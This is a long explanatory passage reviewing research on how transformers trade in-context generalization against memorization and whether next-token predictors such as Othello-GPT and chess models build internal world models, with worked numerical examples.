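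Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small commercial language model from Google, to memorize certain data, and found that this could reduce its ability to learn from the prompt. In their theory, a network selects, for each input, between an answer stored in its weights and an answer based on the prompt. If the network has seen an input only a few times, its stored answer is poor, so it uses the prompt. With more repetitions, the stored answer improves and can replace the one based on the prompt. This is evidence that memorization can also displace learning from the prompt in a model trained on real text. But the model could already learn in context before fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show how much diversity pretraining needs to create that ability.

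*Facts in Stats* (2025) varied the diversity of pretraining data that mixed facts with statistical patterns. Greater diversity improved generalization only when the model trained for long enough. With limited training, an intermediate level of diversity was best. Greater diversity could also slow the learning of individual facts.

Instruction tuning trains a language model on instructions paired with good responses. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that early studies found better results on new tasks after instruction tuning on many different language datasets. One such collection has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. The improvement comes from changes to the weights and from written instructions, so this ability is related to learning tasks from the prompt but is not the same.

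The choice of tasks can matter more than their number. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on 1 to 16 tasks about whole numbers, then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given number. Accuracy on the new task was 0.27 per cent after training on four tasks and 72 per cent after training on eight. The eight included finding the number after a given number, and without that task accuracy fell to 17 per cent. Accuracy was lower with sixteen tasks than with eight, partly because each task had a smaller share of the training. Results varied widely between the three runs, and the experiment tested fine-tuning rather than learning from a prompt.

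The evidence is mixed on whether in-context learning works on tasks unlike any in training. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on some mathematical functions and then gave it examples of others. Its predictions resembled a training function adjusted to fit the new examples. When it had trained on several kinds of function, it tended to use the one with the lowest error on the prompt. According to Kwon and colleagues, recent work on language data likewise found that in-context learning generally succeeds only on data like the training data. A language model that solves an unfamiliar-looking task from a few examples may therefore be combining or adjusting familiar ones, and we could not tell whether it is from a list of the tasks it solves.

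## Why a transformer can stop short of its lowest training loss

Transformers trained on large pools of regression tasks came close to ridge regression, although memorizing the pool would have given a lower training loss. With more training, a transformer can also lose its ability to learn in context, which researchers call transience. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Singh and others (2023) saw this happen in a task where a transformer can find the right label by copying it from earlier in the sequence. The ability disappeared when training went on long enough.

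Four explanations cover both effects. They differ on whether the general solution and the memorized one compete inside the network or are stages of a single fit.

### Loss against complexity

In that paper, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues compared transformers with the two ideal predictors in three settings: regression, labelling items, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. For the urns, the memorizing predictor infers which training urn the balls probably came from, while the generalizing predictor relies on the counts of balls drawn so far. The transformers behaved much like one predictor or the other, except at intermediate pool sizes and training times.

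Wurgaft and colleagues modelled a transformer's output as a weighted average:

output = P × memorizing prediction + (1 − P) × generalizing prediction

The weight is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much higher the generalizing predictor's loss is than the memorizing predictor's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the lengths in bits of the shortest descriptions of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to transformers.

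The formula is Bayes' rule with the two predictors as hypotheses and the training data as evidence. An ideal learner would gain equal evidence from every step, but a network's loss falls more and more slowly, so the power 1 − α makes the evidence grow more slowly than N. The complexity term is a starting preference for short descriptions, like the bias of random networks towards simple functions. The researchers estimated a description's length by writing each predictor as a program with the data it needs and taking the size of the smallest compressed file. The memorizing predictor needs a list of all the tasks, so its file grows with the pool.

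Suppose that α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.05 and the complexity term is 5. These values are made up.

| Training steps | Loss term | η | Weight on memorizing, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 22,500 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

Early in training, the transformer behaves more like the predictor with the shorter description, and later more like the one with the lower loss. Doubling the complexity term from 5 to 10 moves the halfway point between them from 10,000 steps to 40,000. A larger pool raises that term and also tends to shrink ΔL, because the two predictors give more similar answers. Time to transience should therefore grow faster than the pool, as Wurgaft and colleagues saw in the urn task.

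The researchers used one set of three constants for 11 training runs with different pool sizes, and repeated this for 72 such sets of runs. On average, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions, including in conditions they had not used for the fitting. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorized more and had a lower fitted β, so complexity seems to be penalized less in larger networks.

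In three of the labelling conditions, the formula gave too little weight to memorizing when pools were small, and the researchers corrected it by multiplying the length of the generalizing program by five. The formula also implies that P eventually gets close to 1, but P often levelled off before that in transformers trained with a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps). Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes helped. In regression, it worked when the rate first rose over 500 steps but failed when it rose over 5,000. The formula also doesn't describe how a network would weigh memorizing against generalizing.

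### Training past the threshold

Raventós and colleagues had found that above their threshold, more training brought networks closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues object that this looks only at the distance from ridge regression. They use a relative distance instead, which is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor:

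relative distance = ½ × (1 + (distance from generalizing − distance from memorizing) / distance between the two predictors)

In a made-up example, the two predictors are 1 apart. A network is 0.40 from the generalizing one and 0.90 from the memorizing one, so its relative distance is 0.25. After more training, the distances are 0.35 and 0.75, and the relative distance is 0.30. The network has moved closer to both predictors, by 0.05 to the generalizing one and by 0.15 to the memorizing one.

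This is what Wurgaft and colleagues saw in regression with pools of 256 and 512 slopes over 100,000 steps. They call it a refutation, but Raventós and colleagues' measurement is still valid, since the networks did get closer to ridge regression. The new measurement removes a reason to think the networks would never turn back, but it doesn't show that they would. Wurgaft and colleagues say only that this is likely and may take very long training.

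The two groups also differ on timing. In Raventós and colleagues' small networks, the training step at which a network began to move away from ridge regression increased more slowly than the size of the pool. Wurgaft and colleagues, working mostly on a different task, timed a later point, when a network is equally far from both predictors. Both results could hold if networks with larger pools take much longer to go from the first point to the second.

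### A race between two circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, used the labelling task to look for a mechanism. They gave each of K random items a label of +1 or −1 before training. Each sequence showed 100 labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label. A network could predict the missing label by storing all K labels in its weights, or by finding the item's earlier appearance and copying the label. A one-layer transformer memorized when K was well below 10,000 and copied when K was well above that.

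Nguyen and Reddy's transformer had enough capacity to reach a lower training loss. When they trained its feed-forward part on its own, that part could memorize as many as 50,000 items.

They proposed that the network scores each label by adding the contributions of a memorizing part and a copying part. Gradient descent strengthens the copying part in proportion to the remaining error. If the memorizing part learns the labels first, no error remains and copying never develops. A larger K slows memorizing but does not directly affect copying.

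This makes the threshold predictable. In separate experiments, the time to memorize grew as K^0.7. In their theory, the time to learn copying grows in proportion to the sequence length N. Setting the two times equal gives

threshold ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

Doubling the sequence length should therefore raise the threshold about 2.7 times. The transformers' measured exponent was 1.41, which also gives a factor of about 2.7. This is strong evidence for a race, because the prediction uses an exponent from networks that had no copying part.

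The race also explains why chance matters near the threshold. Among about 250 runs with 9,666 items, the networks either learned to copy fairly early or did not learn it at all. Learning to copy also depends on an accidental feature of the data. When the labels are random, the repeated item's label is slightly more likely than not to be the more common label in the sequence, and this weak hint starts the copying part in the right direction. Nguyen and Reddy removed the hint by giving every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind. Many runs then never learned to copy, and the threshold was much higher.

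Once copying works, little error remains and memorizing becomes very slow, but it continues. If a penalty acts on the strength of copying, w, the loss is approximately

c × e^(−w) + (λ/2) × w²

where λ sets the penalty and c falls from 1 towards 0 as the network memorizes. The table gives the strength with the lowest total for λ = 0.001. The last column assumes that the memorizing part contributes nothing on new items, where guessing has a loss of 0.69.

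| c | Best copying strength, w | Loss on training items | Loss on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.65 |

The network loses its ability to handle new items while its training loss keeps falling. Weight decay removes the general rule here, whereas in grokking it removed the memorized answers. The rule goes because memorizing has made copying unnecessary, and keeping the weights that copy adds to the penalty. Nguyen and Reddy saw the ability disappear only when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the feed-forward weights, so they have not explained why it disappears under ordinary weight decay.

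### Four strategies and two thresholds

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a pool of K ten-state Markov chains. A network can generalize from how often single states occur or from which state follows which. After the sequence A B A B A B, single-state counts make A and B equally likely to come next, while pair counts predict A, because A has always followed B. A network can also use either kind of count to recognize the chain and retrieve the probabilities it has stored for that chain.

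Gibson and colleagues found a circuit for each strategy by ablating one connection at a time and measuring how much the output changed.

| Strategy | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Generalize from single states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feed-forward layer turns the average into a prediction. |
| Memorize, using single states | The network combines the same average with the current state, and the feed-forward layers retrieve the chain's probabilities. |
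| Generalize from pairs | The first attention layer adds the previous state to each position. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. |
| Memorize, using pairs | The first layer encodes each neighbouring pair. The second attention layer averages the codes into a "task vector", and the last feed-forward layer combines this with the current state. |

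The circuit that generalizes from pairs is an induction head, which researchers had already identified in large language models. To test the task vector, Gibson and colleagues copied it from a sequence produced by one chain into a sequence produced by another. The network then predicted using the first chain's probabilities, so it uses the vector to choose a chain.

All the networks began by generalizing from single states. With fewer than about 94 chains they went on to memorize, and with more they learned to generalize from pairs. This lower threshold depends on how quickly a network memorizes relative to how quickly it learns to generalize from pairs. When the researchers slowed only the learning of attention to the previous state, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the last feed-forward layer the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about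 tenfold.

Above 94 chains, networks still memorized eventually, up to an estimated limit of about 7,000. The time for which they kept the general solution was roughly proportional to

1 / (7,000 − K)²

By this formula, compared with a network with 1,000 chains, one with 4,000 keeps it four times as long and one with 6,000 keeps it 36 times as long. The limit is an extrapolation, because no training run can show that a network will never memorize, but it is close to the earlier estimate from the share of chains that networks memorized.

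Gibson and colleagues attribute this upper threshold to limited capacity, which they studied in a simplified model that keeps only the task-vector circuit. Adding a hidden layer to the part that encodes pairs hardly changed the threshold, but removing a hidden layer from the part that turns the task vector into probabilities cut the threshold to a tenth of its value. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in retrieving thousands of sets of probabilities rather than in recognizing the chain.

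However, a task vector does not prove that a model has memorized its training chains. The simplified model, without an induction head, predicted new chains nearly as well as possible when it had a very large pool of training chains and a vector of at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold the ten-by-ten table of probabilities.

### The general rule as an unfinished fit

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and loss of generalization with kernel regression, a model that cannot form circuits. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input by combining the training outputs according to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. With the kernels they studied, it fits the parts of the target function that are low-degree polynomials in the numbers in the prompt before the more complicated parts. The target function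 is the memorizing predictor, because it is the best predictor for the training data.

On the regression task, the fit goes through three phases as the number of training sequences grows:

1. The model learns the degree-one part. It multiplies the new input by the average slope in the pool and ignores the examples in the prompt.
2. It learns the main degree-three part, which multiplies each example's x by its y, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the new input. With L examples of d coordinates each, its estimate is on average: average slope + L/(L + d + 1) × (true slope − average slope).
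3. It learns parts of higher degree. These depend on finer statistics of the pool and pull the estimate towards the nearest stored slope.

The estimate in phase two works for new slopes because it depends on the pool only through the average slope. With 16 examples and eight coordinates, it recovers 64 per cent (16/25) of the difference between the true slope and that average. Ridge regression does better, but its main component is the same.

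The earlier pool with only the slopes +1 and −1 shows how this is possible. When the noise variance is 0.25, the memorizing predictor's estimate simplifies to tanh(4s), where s is the sum of x × y over the examples. Suppose a learner can only output a fixed multiple of s. With four examples and normally distributed inputs, the multiple with the lowest training loss is s/6.25. For a new slope of 0.2 and four noiseless examples with x = 1, s is 0.8. The restricted learner estimates 0.13, which is much closer to the true slope than the memorizing predictor's 0.997. The same restriction makes it less accurate on the stored slope of 1, where it estimates 0.64 and the memorizing predictor estimates 1.

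Turnbull and Simon tested a similar case with three coordinates and four slopes. They chose the slopes to average zero and spread equally in every direction. A two-layer network with a frozen random first layer predicted new tasks almost perfectly, and it had still not memorized the four slopes after a billion training sequences. A network can therefore generalize without a large pool.

The kernel results rely partly on theory, because the exact computations stopped at about 50,000 sequences, before the third phase, while the theoretical curves continue to 10¹². Networks with a frozen first layer did reach that phase, after about ten million sequences. Most of the experiments also used a kernel the researchers built for this task by removing components they knew to be irrelevant, which greatly reduces the data needed. They expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way with enough data.

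Turnbull and Simon tested this more directly by training 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 slopes, adjusting each pool to have an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. One pool otherwise consisted of ordinary random draws. The other two were symmetric, which removes skewness. One of these had 0.3 times the usual fourth-order statistic (kurtosis, which for a single variable measures how heavy the tails are), and the other had none.

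All the transformers first approached ridge regression. The one with ordinary draws then memorized earliest, the one with reduced kurtosis memorized later, and the one with no kurtosis was still generalizing when training ended. All had the same number of tasks, so task diversity measured by that number cannot explain the difference. Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is how closely the pool resembles a normal distribution, and that a large random pool helps because it resembles one more closely.

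### Why linear attention cannot show the loss

The best-developed mathematical theory of in-context regression uses linear attention and no feed-forward layers. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the error of a simplified model of this kind when the number of coordinates is very large. A model trained on few tasks does well on those tasks but badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grows, there is a sharp transition after which the model also does well on new ones. The number of tasks needed is proportional to the number of coordinates, which fits the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured.

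This model reduces the examples to the sum of x × y and the sum of y², then multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a slope. The memorizing predictor has to compare the examples with every stored slope and weight each one by an exponential, which the matrix cannot do. With eight coordinates, the matrix has 72 entries, while a pool of 256 slopes contains 2,048 numbers, so the model can adapt to the pool as a whole but cannot store the individual tasks. Turnbull and Simon point out that such theories therefore cannot show a network generalizing first and memorizing later.

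### Rival circuits or plain underfitting

In all four explanations, networks reach the general solution first because it is easier, whether that means it has a shorter description, is faster to learn or has a lower degree. In all four, more training also favours memorizing if the network has room to memorize and benefits from it.

Nguyen and Reddy, and Gibson and colleagues, argue that separate circuits compete inside the model, while Turnbull and Simon argue that the general solution is the memorizing solution before training has finished fitting it. Turnbull and Simon's kernel machines show that a rise and fall in performance on new tasks is not evidence of competing circuits. But the kernel machines are not evidence that transformers work without competing circuits, since two systems can behave alike and compute differently. In the Markov-chain transformers, interventions did find separate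 pathways, and slowing one of them moved the threshold.

The answer may also depend on the task. In regression, the general solution has a higher training loss than the memorizing one, so "underfitting" is accurate. In the labelling task, copying predicts every training label correctly, and the network stops copying only because of the penalty on its weights. Turnbull and Simon limit their analysis to linear regression with normally distributed inputs, although they expect something similar in other settings.

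Their transformer test is also a problem for the formula that weighs loss against complexity. The memorizing predictors for the three pools had almost the same loss, and a symmetric pool should, if anything, compress better because half of it determines the rest. The formula would therefore predict little or no delay, but the transformers with symmetric pools memorized later or not at all. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that a crucial limitation of their analysis is how it links compressed file size to a solution's complexity for a transformer. They suggest instead measuring how many weights a particular architecture effectively needs to implement a solution.

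## Internal models of the world in next-token predictors

The transformers trained on Markov chains computed a task vector that identified which chain generated a sequence, although no single token identified the chain. Other sequences also depend on something that isn't in the tokens, such as the position on a game board. A network could predict such a sequence using only which tokens tend to appear near which others, or it could track the situation that produces the sequence and work out what can come next. Researchers call an internal representation of that situation and its rules a world model if the network uses it to make its predictions.

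A network that predicts new sequences accurately has not simply stored its training data, but it may rely on either a world model or a large set of statistical shortcuts. A successful probe doesn't show which. Suppose a network's activations contain only a list of the moves played so far. A flexible probe could learn the rules of the game from its own training examples and reconstruct the board from that list. The probe, not the network, would then be computing the board. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also preserve some of the input. They still need to intervene on the activations to find out whether the network uses the information the probe reads.

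### A transformer trained on Othello moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran these tests on Othello, where two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. If a row has an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one, Black can play on the empty square and capture the white disc. If the middle disc were black, that row would no longer make the move legal.

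Li and colleagues wrote each Othello game as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next square. The lists do not include the colours of the discs or which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. A version trained on about 140,000 human championship games made illegal predictions 5.17 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, they also removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the random training set. The error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

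The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified more than 20 per cent of the squares in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent in the trained network's seventh layer and 26.2 per cent in the same layer of an untrained network.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified it as holding a different disc. They did this in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on activations that still reflect the original board. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal predictions and missed legal moves. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000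 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The second test is stronger evidence of a world model, since the network could not have learned the right moves for those boards from any game in the training data.

### Mine and theirs

According to Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, linear probes had failed because they were trained to read an Othello disc's colour, while the network represents whether the disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Suppose one direction in its activations is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so reading its colour requires multiplying by whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

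Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were about 75 per cent accurate. About 53 per cent of the squares in the data are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76 per cent. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6 per cent. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. A transformer can do this easily because the players alternate, so a move's position in the list shows who made it.

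A linear code also makes it simpler to intervene. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations changed the owner of a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors compared with 2.73.

The network's model of the board does not explain everything it does. In the second half of a game, the network often found the right moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Editing the modeled board still worked in these positions, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits, some of which don't need the full board. Later evidence that Othello-GPT uses many local rules fits this suggestion.

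Other architectures also learn the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They matched the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The features were very similar across models.

### Chess games and player skill

Interventions had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the cause was too few training games, and trained transformers on 16 million human chess games to predict the written record of each game one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. None of the 100 sampled games it played matched a training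 game beyond the tenth turn.

Linear probes identified which piece, if any, was on each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen found the piece it was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the written game unchanged. After this edit, 92.0 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, up from 40.5 per cent before it. The edit also blurred the network's representation of where other pieces were, which may be why the rate was not higher.

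The game records did not include the players' ratings, but strong and weak players choose different moves, so an estimate of skill helps with prediction. A probe distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. Karvonen computed a "skill" direction and added it to the activations. When games against a chess program began with 20 random moves, the network won 43.2 per cent with the added direction and 16.7 per cent without it. One explanation is that the random moves looked like weak play, so the network predicted more weak moves. That would mean its low win rate came partly from predicting weak players accurately, even though it could play better.

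### Program states and a control for the probe

Computer programs allow a more direct check on what a probe has learned for itself rather than read from the model. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which commands such as "move" and "turn left" steer a robot around a grid. Each training example contained five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The examples never included the robot's position between commands. The trained transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

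Jin and Rinard probed a language model's activations as it wrote a program for a robot, looking for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1 per cent. To test how much of this the probe had worked out from a record of the commands, they changed what the commands meant. For example, "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained a new probe to read the resulting states from the original activations. If the activations held only a record of the commands, the new probe should have done as well as the old one.

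Jin and Rinard's probe for the robot's state scored 79.1 per cent with the original command meanings, 76.7 per cent when only left and right were swapped, and 66.7 per cent with stranger meanings. The drop is evidence that the activations contain the robot's actual state in some form. But a probe can clearly score well with the wrong meanings, so I think 79.1 per cent alone would have been weak evidence. With a more flexible probe, the drop under the stranger meanings was 6.2 points instead of 12.4. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings rather than the activations, so their control does not test whether the transformer uses the robot's state to choose commands.

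### Belief states

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. In other settings, the observations often only make some hidden states more likely than others, and the best a predictor can do is keep a probability for each. This distribution, given everything observed so far, is called a belief state, though the term does not imply conscious belief.

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it outputs 1 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.2. Otherwise it outputs 0. After each output, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these rules starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state and sees a 1. The update takes three steps:

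1. Multiply each belief by the probability of the output in that state. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B.
2. Divide by the sum, 0.5. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.
3. Allow for a possible switch. The belief in A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which leaves 0.26 for B.

The probability that the next output is also 1 is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. In general, if η is the belief state written as a row of probabilities, the update after output x is

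η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability of producing x and moving to state j, starting from state i. The column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries of the row above the line, so that the new beliefs sum to one.

With two hidden states, every belief state is a point on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B". With three, it is a point in a triangle. For a three-state process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer to predict the outputs of Mess3. A linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle closely reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the data also worked on the rest. A map fitted after shuffling the belief states among the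 inputs sent every point to the centre, so the fitting procedure alone had not produced the fractal.

In Mess3, belief states that lie far apart also give different next-token predictions, so a network that represented only its predictions would show similar geometry. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer must remember it to predict the third. Distances between the transformer's representations correlated much more strongly with distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

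For the second process, this geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers. The final layer alone did not have it, which makes sense because that layer only has to produce the next prediction. The linear map is a kind of probe, so the same caution applies.

### Walkers on a grid

In all these experiments, a network with a low loss tracked the process that generated its data. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines whether networks with the same loss must also represent that process in the same way. The study trained transformers and recurrent networks on the same sequences and calculated the lowest possible loss exactly.

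A walker starts at the origin of a grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. In the simplest version it has to end at the origin, and every path that does so is equally likely. The network sees the first few moves and predicts the next. If the walker is at (x, y) with τ steps left, the exact probabilities come from

a = (x + y)/τ  and  b = (x − y)/τ

| Next move | Probability | At (2, 0) after 4 moves |
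|---|---|---|
| Left | ¼(1 + a)(1 + b) | 0.316 |
| Right | ¼(1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.191 |
| Up | ¼(1 − a)(1 + b) | 0.246 |
| Down | ¼(1 + a)(1 − b) | 0.246 |

The walker is to the right of its goal, so left is the most likely move. The path it took to get there makes no difference, so right, right, up, down leads to the same probabilities as left, right, right, right. The position and the time are enough to predict the probabilities of all the walker's future moves, so the researchers treat them as the state of this small world.

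In a second version, the walker ends at one of two points. In a third, it returns to the origin around obstacles. The researchers trained 36 transformers, all of which came within 0.015 per cent of the lowest possible loss. They also trained 60 recurrent networks, which came equally close on the first two versions. With obstacles, the smallest recurrent networks had losses up to 0.25 per cent above the minimum, while the larger ones matched the transformers.

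The transformers compute the walker's position by averaging. Their first attention layer gives nearly equal weight to every move so far. It represents left and right as opposite vectors, and up and down as another opposite pair, so the average of the vectors is the walker's position divided by the number of moves. After left, right, right, right, this is (0.5, 0). The layer also averages a code for each move's place in the sequence, which gives the time. This one layer removes all information about the order of the moves.

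The layer's output is therefore close to three coordinates: x/t, y/t and the logarithm of t, where t is the number of moves so far. An ordinary probe would only show that these can be read from the activations. A map fitted in the other direction, from the three coordinates to the activations, explained 86 to 99 per cent of the variance, so the activations at this stage contain little apart from the state of the world. They were also very similar between transformers trained on different versions of the task, with a similarity score of 0.95 to 0.97 among the well-trained ones, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. The feed-forward part then turned the shared coordinates into predictions for the particular version, and the similarity dropped sharply.

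Linear probes could read the same coordinates from the recurrent networks' memory activations. But the three coordinates explained only about 48 to 79 per cent of the variance in those activations, and no stage of the computation separated them from other information. The recurrent networks' predictions were still just as good. A researcher who ran only the ordinary probes would have concluded that both kinds of network represent the world in the same way.

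I think the recurrent networks have a world model too. They have to track the position because their memory is their only record of earlier moves. For example, obstacles block both left and right at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the next move is equally likely to be up or down at all three. The later moves differ, so a recurrent network has to distinguish these positions.

Telling (0, 0) from (2, 0) does not help a one-layer transformer with any prediction, because its attention layer rereads the original moves each time and its activations after attention at one step affect only the prediction made at that step. The coordinates still describe the activations well, most likely because the same averaging is used for every position and removing the distinction at these three would take extra computation.

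The grid walkers are a very simple case. The moves determine the walker's position exactly, the networks saw at most eight moves, and the researchers did not test them on a different kind of data. These results are not evidence that large language models have a separate stage of this kind, but they show that the loss does not determine whether a network has one.

### Features that the next token does not need

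The transformers on the grid and in the second belief-state experiment both kept information that made no difference to the next token. This seems odd for networks trained on nothing but next-token prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain it by following the gradient. Every position in a sequence contributes to the training loss and uses the same weights. A feature at one position can therefore develop in three ways:

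- direct learning: the feature helps to predict the next token at that position, and the error there trains it.
- pre-caching: attention at later positions reads the feature, and the errors there train it.
- circuit sharing: the weights that compute the feature are useful at other positions, and they compute it at this one as well.

The three parts make up the whole gradient. To test their importance, Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences that began with random tokens and then repeated whichever token had been most frequent. During the random part, a running record of the most frequent token doesn't help predict the next token, but transformers trained normally kept one anyway. The researchers then blocked pre-caching by stopping gradients from passing between positions, and blocked circuit sharing by using separate weights for the two parts of the sequence. With both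 blocked, probes recovered the record much less reliably. Restoring either one made the probes more reliable.

In Othello, the useless features are the squares that have no effect on the current legal moves. Linear probes read these squares less accurately than the others, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues calculated how far each of the three parts of the gradient pushed a square's representation towards its final form, summed over all of training. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for these totals in arbitrary units. Positive numbers mean a push towards the final form.

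| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning had no clear effect on how the network represents squares that do not affect the legal moves, and the other two parts account for that representation. This explains why the network's representation of the board is fairly complete but less reliable on squares that do not currently matter.

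Small models trained on children's stories gave a similar result for text. Without pre-caching, their loss rose substantially, from 2.53 to 3.29. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as before, so the models can learn simple syntax from next-token prediction alone. Something else must have gotten worse, and the only candidate the experiment identified is a feature that tracks how far into the story a passage comes.

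Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues studied an already trained one, Google's Gemma 2, which has about 2 billion weights. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that mostly affected the next token or mostly affected later ones were more often about code and other formal text than those in between. The features that mattered most for later tokens contributed less than other features to a simple predictor of tokens up to five places ahead, so storing information for later use is different from planning what to write.

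## Accurate prediction without a coherent world model

The Othello and chess networks keep track of the board, and they nearly always make legal moves. But legal moves are weak evidence that a network keeps track of the board, because a network can predict well at almost every step and still lack a consistent picture of the situation that produces the data.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a variant of Connect-4 to illustrate how a model can predict accurately without a coherent world model. Two players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full, even if someone gets four in a row. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random without seeing the board is certain to make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of possible positions, because no column is full in those positions.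 The paper proves that a model has recovered the rules completely if it allows exactly the legal tokens in every state, but this guarantee does not extend to a model that is nearly right.

### Two tests from automata theory

A deterministic finite automaton is a finite set of states with a rule that fixes the next state for each state and token. A board game is one example, with the board as its state. Another is a made-up travel card that starts with two rides, the most it can hold. The token "ride" uses one up, and "refill" brings the card back to two.

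| Rides left | "ride" | "refill" | "ride, ride" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | legal | legal | legal |
| 1 | legal | legal | illegal |
| 0 | illegal | legal | illegal |

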